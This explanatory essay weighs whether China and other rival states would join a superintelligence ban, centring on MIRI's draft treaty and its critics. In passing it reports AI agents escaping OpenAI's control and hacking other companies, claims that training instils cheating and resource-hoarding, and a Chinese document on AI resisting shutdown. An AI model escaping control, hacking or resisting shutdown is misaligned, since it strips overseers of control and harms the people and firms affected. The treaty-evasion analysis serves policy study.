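# Would China and other rival states join an international ban on superintelligence?

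## What a ban on superintelligence would ask of a state

An international ban on superintelligence is a proposed treaty under which governments would agree not to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people, and would let one another check that they were complying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published an example of such a treaty in November 2025. MIRI's researchers think that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction, whoever built it, and that governments that understood this would accept a worldwide ban. Their critics expect China, Russia and other rivals of the United States to refuse, to sign and cheat, or to agree only to something milder. Much of the dispute is about what exactly a government would be signing, and MIRI's draft is useful here even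 to readers who dislike it, because it gives specific numbers and a procedure for withdrawing.

### The terms

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as defined in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the report that contains MIRI's draft treaty. No one has disclosed building such a system. The treaty text defines ASI more narrowly, as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply that test before the system existed, so under the same article, anyone who exceeds the draft's limits on AI training without permission is presumed to be trying to build ASI, whatever their intent.

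Those limits concern compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, computers adjust a model's billions of numerical settings until it performs well. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP; 10^24 FLOP is a trillion trillion operations. The unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or roughly 10^15 operations per second.

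Loss of control means AI systems acting in ways that their developers and governments can no longer stop or correct. The MIRI team worries mainly about this danger, though the draft does not define the phrase. They argue that a halt would also reduce other risks, including mass unemployment, terrorist misuse and war between states, so a government might support a halt without sharing their fear of losing control.

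In American government documents, "Super Intelligence" means AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, including any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so the meaning may change. For now, an American official who talks about rules for Super Intelligence may not mean anything like ASI.

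### Limits on training

The first article of MIRI's draft is the general promise. A state undertakes not to develop ASI, to stop anyone in its territory from doing so, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development elsewhere. The fourth sets the limits on training:

| Type of training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
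| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition, with case-by-case exemptions for safe uses |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition |

The upper limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first of them GPT-4. A state that signed would give up training new models at a scale that companies passed years ago. The MIRI team chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They expect negotiators to argue about the number.

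Training runs in the middle band would be legal but heavily supervised. Before starting one, a state would report it to a new technical body and provide the training code, supervised access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. These rules would apply to every member, so a laboratory in Brazil or France would need American and Chinese approval to train a medium-sized model.

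### Counting the chips

Training limits would be hard to check without knowing where the hardware is, so the draft forbids any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The limit is based on how long training would take. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore complete a run that should have been reported, but would be slow to complete a prohibited one.

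Each state would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find every larger cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and hand over a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers where available. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within its own borders. Private owners could keep their hardware. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move to a bigger site, and their owners would then work on them remotely.

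Verification inside the declared facilities would be continuous. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning computations to check whether they match what was declared. If the technical body could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

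Scher and colleagues say that smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They say it is unclear whether a cluster of 1,000 could be found, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. The legal limit of 16 is far below the size at which they are confident of detection. They hope that sales records, police powers and whistleblowers would expose the smaller clusters. All three depend to some extent on a government wanting to find the chips, and its rivals worry that it might not want to.

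New chips are easier to control, at least for now, because so few companies make the advanced ones. The technical body would track each AI chip from the factory to its final data centre. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also cap total production, so that no member could stockpile chips and then abandon the treaty.

### Restricting research

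Limits on hardware would become less effective if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, after four years, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. They propose restricting research into better algorithms, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

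The restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which a state could not fund, host, teach or publish. Every member would need a domestic agency with the power to punish violations.

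Checking compliance means keeping track of people. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who now work close to them, and the home state could sit in. Officials could also monitor where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The MIRI team estimates that the top AI companies together have around 5,000 researchers, few enough to follow. The team is less sure about small projects. A handful of people pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers might well escape notice, and a suspicious government would probably see this as the weakest part of the scheme.

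### States outside the agreement

Members would also have to restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out. The draft sets a presumption of denial for selling AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to any non-member. Other advanced chips could be sold to non-members only with authorisation. The technical body would track sales of AI chips among members but would presume approval, so access to hardware is one of the draft's main inducements to join. If a state went ahead with ASI anyway, members could impose sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and as a last resort launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

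### Who would decide

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement. It sets policy and the budget, appoints the head of the technical body and can veto that body's decisions. The council acts only by consensus, so either country can block a decision.

The consensus rule also applies to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Once the Council calls for one, the state must give access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Read literally, though, the rule would let Washington or Beijing stop the Council from calling for an inspection on its own soil, a protection that no other member would have. The draft partly makes up for this by having both powers run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything that the technical body collects. Routine monitoring of declared sites also would not need a new vote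 each time. Still, a government would notice this veto when deciding whether to trust the other side.

Other states would have much less say. The Council could bring in new members or invite selected governments to its discussions, but Scher and colleagues don't specify which. It could also amend the treaty on its own, while ordinary members could only make recommendations. The MIRI team accepts that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other strong states would join only if it served their interests. Under the proposal, Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, would declare itself bound by the treaty without being a party, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

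A state could leave the agreement by giving 12 months' notice. During that time, it would have to either ship its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. Because the agreement has no end date and they think the halt might last decades, a government would have to treat signing as close to irreversible.

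### What would stay legal

The treaty would stop developers from building more capable general-purpose models, but much of today's AI would remain available. People could keep using the models that existed when the treaty took effect, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Small training runs would need no permission. Developers could still build systems for particular jobs, such as self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, drug discovery and industrial robots, and the technical body could exempt some of these from the training limits. Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring.

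The promise about existing models depends on when governments sign, however. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running the AI systems of the time did not obviously do much to bring ASI closer, so they could focus on training and leave use mostly unrestricted. If governments waited until models could do a substantial part of AI research, the treaty would have to control what people run on their chips as well as what they train. That would require more intrusive monitoring, and a government that signed later might have to accept stricter terms than those in the 2025 text.

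### The choices open to a government

By early October 2026 no government appears to have proposed a ban of this kind, though individual legislators have. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit ASI and freeze work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, which considers the bill unlikely to pass Congress. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that the bill would also steer American policy towards international agreements. In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban ASI at home and require the government to champion a worldwide prohibition. That description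 comes from *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* by Miotti, a supporter whose nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for a ban. Neither bill represents its government's position. MIRI's team said in 2025 that the political will was missing, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this in the conference version of their report the following July.

No one with the power to make such an offer has yet done so, so any prediction about China or another rival is about a hypothetical offer. A government could respond to one in four ways, which people debating the question often fail to distinguish.

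A state could join and comply, which under MIRI's draft treaty means declaring its chips, admitting foreign inspectors and keeping its researchers from working on banned topics for as long as the treaty lasts.

A state could join and cheat, for instance by leaving a cluster off the register or letting a small team continue banned research in secret. When it signs, a state that plans to cheat looks the same as one that plans to comply, so willingness to sign is only weak evidence of what a state would do afterwards. Withdrawing with the required notice would not be cheating, because it breaks no rule.

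A state could refuse to join and become what is known as a holdout. It would remain free to train any AI it liked, while member states tried to cut off its chip supply and pressure it to stop.

A state could also accept something weaker, such as a hotline, advance notice of large training runs or a pledge not to use AI for certain attacks. MIRI treats steps like these as early stages on the way to the full agreement, but a government might be content to stop there. A ban has to bind its members not to develop ASI and let them check one another's compliance. The exact figures can vary, so a treaty with a training limit of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24 could still be a ban. A promise to notify one another before training ever larger models would not be one, even if many states signed it, because they could still develop ASI.

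## The case that China and other rivals would join

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that rival states would join a ban in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page of it, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, opens with their answer: "Not if they understand the threat." They don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

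1. If anyone builds ASI with methods like today's, everyone dies, including whoever built it.
2. National leaders want to survive.
3. National leaders can come to understand the first point.

Leaders who understood it would therefore sign a ban, keep to it and help enforce it against others.

### Why the builder would die too

Yudkowsky and Soares call AI development "a race to suicide". They argue that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner would gain nothing, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its makers want. Scher and colleagues attribute this difficulty to how AI is made. Its behaviour emerges from automated training rather than from code that programmers write line by line, and nobody can go into the finished model and give it a chosen goal. Soares told Exame, in *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), that training on hundreds of millions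 of hard problems instils whatever behaviour helps to solve them, including hoarding resources and cheating. A much more capable AI could wipe people out by competing with them for resources, even if it did not hate them. A Chinese state laboratory would face the same problem as an American company.

If that is right, a rival's progress is no reason to speed up. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made this point on the Clearer Thinking podcast when he said that "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control" (*Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, 2026).

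MIRI states the first premise with varying confidence. The book's central sentence, quoted by The Decoder in *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, is a flat prediction that everyone on Earth will die. MIRI (2026) wrote in May that "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Soares compares the book's title to a warning that a bus going over a cliff will kill its passengers. He told Exame that a tree might catch the bus, but that common sense is to stop the bus before arguing about the odds.

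Others reject the premise or think it unproven, including three critics at the AI company Mechanize, who replied to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), and Kraus (2025), in a review titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. A government could overestimate or underestimate the danger, but its decision to sign would depend on what its leaders believed.

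### From wanting to survive to signing

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments take risks and start wars but do not pursue their own destruction. They cite North Korea, which defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them against its enemies.

The example is less comforting than they suggest. North Korea's leaders judged that nuclear weapons would make them safer, and built them despite the pressure. On MIRI's view, building a superintelligence would itself be fatal, so a government that reasoned about it as North Korea did about nuclear weapons would make a deadly mistake. The example shows that leaders avoid what they know will kill them, but not that they will recognise the danger of a superintelligence before they have one.

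Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced a ban elsewhere, the pause would probably last a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. They expect that the two countries together could bring in nearly every other state through their influence and the draft's inducements and penalties. Soares similarly told Exame that an agreement between the two would be enough to stop any company or third country from reaching superintelligence alone. If they are right, most of the uncertainty about whether rival states would join concerns China, at least at first.

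### A claim about informed leaders

None of this is a forecast that President Xi Jinping would sign a treaty if offered one now. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about ASI to agree to halt development. They believe political will would appear if leaders understood the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise leave open whether leaders will come to believe the danger is real. When asked about political will in May 2026, Bourgon said he had no answer for how world leaders would reach a broad consensus.

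So a Chinese refusal today would not refute the argument, though there is good evidence that Beijing would refuse to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*) that China's government has rejected calls to slow down because it sees them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. The economics writer Noah Smith seems to accept MIRI's conditional but to doubt that anyone has met the condition. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), he wrote that people worried about AI still need to make China "properly scared".

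Bourgon has some hope that explaining the danger to leaders can change their minds. He said that when he describes the AI companies' plans to policymakers in Washington, including the plan to have AI systems solve the safety problems that people have not, many reply that it sounds crazy. He also cited President Reagan, who was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack on the United States. Bourgon credits the film with much of Reagan's willingness to negotiate with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. This suggests that a leader's view of a danger can change quickly. But Bourgon acknowledged that the cases differ, because Reagan already knew what nuclear weapons did to cities. The treaty Reagan signed with Gorbachev also left both countries with thousands of warheads.

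A disaster might persuade leaders faster. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, have interviewed arms control negotiators. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they told Shapira that they expect no treaty on the present course, but do expect a rogue AI incident that kills people, after which Trump would deal directly with Xi. But Jeremie Harris said the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped does not yet exist, so the two leaders might still not reach a deal that either could trust.

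In the meantime, MIRI favours smaller steps. Bourgon suggested that the two governments first agree to stop companies from releasing publicly downloadable models with dangerous abilities, such as expert-level hacking. Each side could check compliance just by looking at what the other's companies had published. Later steps could include giving notice of large training runs and accounting for chips. He doubts there are 10 or 20 years for this.

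### If the danger looks smaller

Scher and colleagues argue that even leaders who do not accept that ASI would almost certainly kill everyone should want a halt. Many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, they write, and that should be reason enough. They point out that governments impose strict safeguards on nuclear plants and other industries against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

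This is a strong argument about what governments ought to do, but it is weaker than the original argument as a prediction of what they will do. A leader who accepts the 10% figure also thinks that the country that builds ASI first will probably survive, perhaps with an enormous advantage, and so again has reason to care what the rival is doing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to gamble if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a 10% risk is not much higher than 5%.

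A government might also want a ban to reduce the risk of war, misuse or mass unemployment, whatever it thought about losing control of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues add that a superintelligence that obeyed its owner might give that owner unrivalled economic and military power. The leaders of a country that expected to lose the race might therefore prefer that nobody build one, even if they thought the winner could control it.

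The remaining dangers give governments a less direct reason to ban superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive them, and governments have easier ways to reduce some of them. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the risks of AI. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he worried most about deepfakes and influence campaigns that could upset social stability, then about cyber threats, and did not mention extinction. A government with those priorities could tighten its rules on content and network security while its companies kept training larger models.

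### The memo on China

MIRI circulates a memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026, updated 13 October), to argue that Beijing is already partway to joining a ban. Its 13 short entries, mostly quotations, begin with Xi's call in July for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI presents them as evidence that China has been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017 and wants to coordinate on the problem.

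The quotations support that modest claim, but they do not show that China would accept a ban. The officials in the memo ask for governance frameworks, early warning systems and human control, and none of them proposes a ban. The explicit warnings about extinction or "existential risks" come from researchers, above all Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who appears in four of the 13 entries and is the only person in the memo who has called for a pause. MIRI's source for the 2017 date is China's national AI development plan, which also set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

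MIRI's evidence is also selective. The October version includes a September document in which a Chinese standards body discusses AI that improves itself and resists being shut down. It leaves out the government's rejection of calls to slow down and the Foreign Ministry's complaint that same month, reported by CBS News, that "narratives of threat" disrupt global AI governance.

The memo's selection of evidence fits its purpose. MIRI said in its 2024 communications strategy that its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and in its 2025 fundraising appeal it described regular contact between its staff and policymakers and national security professionals. An American official who hears about a ban is likely to object that China would never agree. The memo gives that official reasons to think China is worth asking, and it is best read as a summary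 of the favourable evidence only.

### Autumn 2026 and the wider support

By September 2026 MIRI could point to more signs of concern. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recounted how AI agents had escaped OpenAI's control over the summer and hacked other companies. Another MIRI post said the global conversation on AI had begun, citing the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives, and calls by AI chief executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. In the interview that Exame published on 22 September, Soares added Xi's remarks on loss of control and Senator Sanders's call for a pause, and said that international agreements tend to come together quickly in a crisis.

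Most of these signs concern opinion in the United States, and even there they were mixed. That month, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that whoever wins AI wins, CBS News reported.

Support for a ban extends well beyond MIRI. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a moratorium on developing superintelligence, though signing it did not commit anyone to a view about what China would do. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, critics including the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander defended such statements as a way to motivate people to work out the details.

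*Guardrails for the machine age*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, comes closer to MIRI's own reasoning. It argues that "no nation can survive an uncontrollable superintelligence" and that Xi and Trump should therefore reach a binding accord. Its proposed terms, which include containment rules for self-improving models and outside safety audits, would still let development continue. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed a plan that would also let development continue. It calls for the major powers to agree to a "verified slowdown" over perhaps a decade. People can accept much of MIRI's account of the danger and still ask governments for less than a ban.

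### The premise that carries the weight

The case depends most on the third premise, that leaders can come to understand the danger. Few people doubt that leaders want to live, and the first premise affects what a government does only if its leaders believe it.

The third premise is also hard to test. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who expect a country to defect are imagining leaders who do not understand the threat. They may be right, but then MIRI could explain any refusal as a failure to understand. A fair test would need evidence of what leaders believed apart from whether they signed, such as their internal risk assessments or what they told their officials. If leaders heard the full case from scientists they trusted, over several years, and still judged the danger small, that would be strong evidence against the third premise. China shows some sign of movement. In November 2026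 the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could come to threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

MIRI's case would suffer more damage if leaders plainly believed that ASI would probably kill them, were offered a ban they could verify, and kept building anyway. That would show that MIRI is wrong to expect leaders who understand the danger to stop. No government has yet been in that position, and the nearest comparison is the heads of AI companies. Scher and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei giving a 10–25% chance of civilisation-scale catastrophe, and OpenAI's Sam Altman calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both kept building. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. This is awkward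 for MIRI but not decisive, because Amodei's estimate is well short of certainty and nobody has offered these men an enforceable halt that would bind their competitors. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman did call for slower development, though Amodei also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies.

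## The case that they would refuse or cheat

Elon Musk is building a technology he fears because he thinks others would build it without him. Sceptics of a ban expect governments to reason the same way. Some of their arguments work only if leaders doubt that superintelligence would kill whoever built it, and MIRI can reply that such leaders have not yet understood the danger. Other arguments still have force even if leaders take the danger very seriously.

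### The prize for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early statement of the sceptics' case in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that ASI would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even let the leading country find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them, so the country in second place could no longer count on its deterrent.

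Aschenbrenner expects extreme safety risks and wants the United States to have enough of a lead to slow down for perhaps six months at a critical moment. But he called a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that took ASI seriously enough to fear it would also see what they could gain by getting it first. He expects leaders who understand ASI to race for it out of fear, which directly challenges MIRI's third premise, the hope that fear will make them stop.

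Yudkowsky and Soares reply that there is no prize for winning, because the winner could not control what it had built. So a government's choice would depend heavily on whether it thought a few extra months of safety work would be enough to control ASI. It would probably race if it agreed with Aschenbrenner that they would be enough, but it would have no reason to if it agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares.

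Others have made similar arguments since. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* predicted that the first country to build ASI would gain new cyberweapons, missile defences and nuclear systems. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that year that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that no country can be a great power without its own cutting-edge AI, and that China would join an agreement only if it expected to come out ahead.

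It is less clear that Beijing is pursuing superintelligence. AI Frontiers points out that the major American laboratories openly say they aim to build superintelligence or human-level AI, while the top Chinese ones talk about the national strategy of leading the world in AI by 2030. Aschenbrenner himself wrote of what China would do "if and when" it woke up to the possibility.

### A rival that expects to catch up

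Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written in May 2026 ahead of a Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, predicts that China would turn down any agreement that seriously limited its AI. McGuire puts China about eight months behind the United States and says Beijing believes it can catch up. As long as Beijing believes that and does not fear punishment for cheating, he thinks it is extremely unlikely to accept limits on its ability to do so. If it did accept them, he argues, nobody could verify the agreement and China would probably break it.

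McGuire's evidence includes the first official American–Chinese dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most serious shared risks. McGuire says the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a similar account and concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations. But both accounts are American. Nobody in Geneva was offering a ban, so the talks are better evidence of what Beijing wanted in 2024 than of how it would respond to a treaty like MIRI's.

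McGuire was no more hopeful after Trump and Xi met again in late September 2026. The two governments agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. At a panel discussion reported by VOA, the American broadcaster, he said that China was still close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, and that these limited results might already be near the most the two countries could agree on. MIRI's draft would go much further by placing foreign inspectors in every large data centre.

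McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen its export controls and hope for good faith, wait for a crisis, or tighten the controls until China lost hope of catching up. He favours tightening them, which he estimates could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing might then welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would be more likely to comply with a deal because it would fear getting caught. He admits that a crisis can work, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first two nuclear agreements within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, having achieved nothing of substance before it. But he considers it reckless to wait for a frightening enough disaster.

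McGuire and MIRI agree that Beijing would not sign today. McGuire's argument concerns leaders who worry more about falling behind than about AI itself, so we can't infer from it what they would do if they came to think ASI would kill them. His preferred remedy could also make a ban less likely, because a United States two years ahead might see less reason to offer one.

### Why two willing governments might still fail

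Even if Washington and Beijing would both rather have a ban that each obeyed than a race, they might still fail to agree because of what political scientists call a commitment problem. Neither government can bind itself to obey the ban in the future, and no court or police force can compel it to.

Each government that signed would have to decide again and again, perhaps for decades, to keep the ban. A president who signed out of fear might have a successor who thought the fear was overblown. A halt is also partly meant to give researchers time to learn how to control ASI, and the closer they came to succeeding, the more tempting it would be for a government to leave the ban and build ASI first.

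How much a country could gain by leaving depends on its breakout time, which is how long it would need to build a prohibited system after abandoning the ban. The other side can prevent this only if

*time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.*

When breakout time is too short, the first country to leave the ban could build ASI before its rival could catch up or intervene. Both governments would know this, so each would have reason to prepare, for example by keeping its best researchers together and its power supplies ready. Each would also see the other preparing, and could not easily tell a precaution from a plan to leave. In a crisis, a government that expected its rival to leave might decide to leave first. Negotiators can foresee this, and if they expect the ban to collapse, they may refuse to sign it, leaving both countries in a race that neither wanted. Aschenbrenner had this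 in mind when he wrote that "breakout" is too easy.

Suppose a state locks inspectors out of a declared site with 100,000 H100s and runs the chips at 40% of their rated speed. They would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025, in about five months. Nobody knows how much computation ASI would take, but those runs did not produce it, so breakout would take longer than five months unless the state had better algorithms or more chips.

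Rivals might refuse or cheat even if they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that description in its title. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of a 2026 game-theory paper by Roussel and colleagues, also argues that racing is not always the best choice and that a moratorium can serve a country's own interests. The rivals may instead be in an assurance game, in which each prefers to stop if the other stops but to race if the other races. A ban can last then, but only while each side is confident enough that the other is complying.

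A leader who was certain that ASI would kill everyone would not be in either game, because that leader would have no reason to race and would want to stop the rival. The commitment problem is therefore most serious for governments that think the danger is large but uncertain. Fully convinced governments would instead face the problem of enforcement.

The rules in MIRI's draft on giving notice and giving up hardware are meant to lengthen breakout time. A state that left and then moved towards ASI would still face the draft's penalties. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if the major powers made clear that they would treat any attempt to build ASI as a threat to their lives, even a leader who disagreed would not want to test them. The supplement cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

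The notice period helps only if the departing state observes it. A state in a hurry would expel the inspectors and keep its chips, and its rivals would have to rely on force. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but China and the United States do. A threat to bomb data centres in either country would be a threat to start a war between nuclear powers, and it would be hard to believe unless the leaders making it were nearly as sure of the danger from superintelligence as MIRI is.

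### The fear of a hidden project

A state could also stay in the ban and cheat. Dodge and Hochberg think China plans to do this. McGuire expects China to refuse limits on AI, but they say it strongly prefers AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while Communist Party members would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They compare China to Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet Union. China's rejection of calls to slow down fits McGuire's prediction better than theirs, though its attitude could change if it saw an advantage in signing.

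American sceptics also point to promises that China has broken. Brookings' *Why should America negotiate with China* lists two of their usual examples: Xi's 2015 pledge at the White House not to militarise China's outposts in the South China Sea, and a 2020 trade deal in which China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services than in 2017 and then fell short. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, although it favours talks with Beijing. These cases are a good reason not to rely on China's word, but they are weaker evidence of how China would behave under a treaty that had resident inspectors and that it had signed because it feared for its own survival.

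The reward for cheating grows as the permitted level falls, and a ban on ASI sets that level at zero. Critics of MIRI's comparison with nuclear treaties illustrate this with warheads. If two countries may keep 1,000 each, one that secretly builds 800 more changes little, but if neither may have any, the same 800 may let it dominate the other.

Each side would suspect the other of cheating. To be confident that the United States had stopped, China would want to know what was happening inside the National Security Agency's data centres, which the agency uses to spy on China. MIRI's draft allows lighter inspections at such sites. These would protect legitimate secrets, but each side would remain unsure about the places where the other could most easily hide a project.

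Dodge and Hochberg go further in their article and call verification almost impossible, because the same AI model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They disclose at the end that an AI system, Claude, largely wrote the section containing this argument. The argument has little bearing on MIRI's draft, which does not depend on judging how people use a model. Its inspectors would count chips and look for prohibited training. But Dodge and Hochberg also claim in that section that computing time and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped, and MIRI disagrees.

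MIRI's researchers argue that governments that believed in the danger would spend billions on inspections and accept intrusive ones. But they don't expect inspectors to find every chip. One member of the team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring worldwide. If one country held all of them in a single cluster, again running at 40% of their rated speed, repeating the largest training runs of 2025 would take about four years with 10,000 H100-equivalents and about a month with 500,000. In practice the chips would probably be scattered, and they would gradually wear out.

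Hidden research is the more serious gap. MIRI's team cites early work suggesting that about two-thirds of recent advances in AI algorithms needed less hardware than 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. A secret group could make much progress before it needed enough chips to attract attention. The team also admits it has no precise definition of the research it wants to ban.

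Even a government that believed ASI would be fatal might want a secret group of its own, if only to learn how far a rival's could get. MIRI's researchers have considered letting an international body run a closely supervised "shadow" project for this purpose, using about as many chips as a cheat might have. The team member who described the idea was unsure about it and said it sometimes looked like chasing a ghost off a cliff.

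### Who would enforce the ban in China

The arguments so far treat China as a single decision-maker. One study instead examines how *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would work under China's one-party rule. The plan proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI, enforced in each country by a regulator with adequate independence from politicians. The study, written by a participant in a policy exercise to find flaws in the plan, argues that several of the plan's assumptions do not hold in China.

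A ban relies on regulators being able to resist political pressure. In 2020 China's securities regulator stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation and alarmed the central authorities. An AI regulator would face the same kind of pressure. If officials wanted a favoured laboratory to succeed, the regulator might overlook an under-reported training run, and then a larger one.

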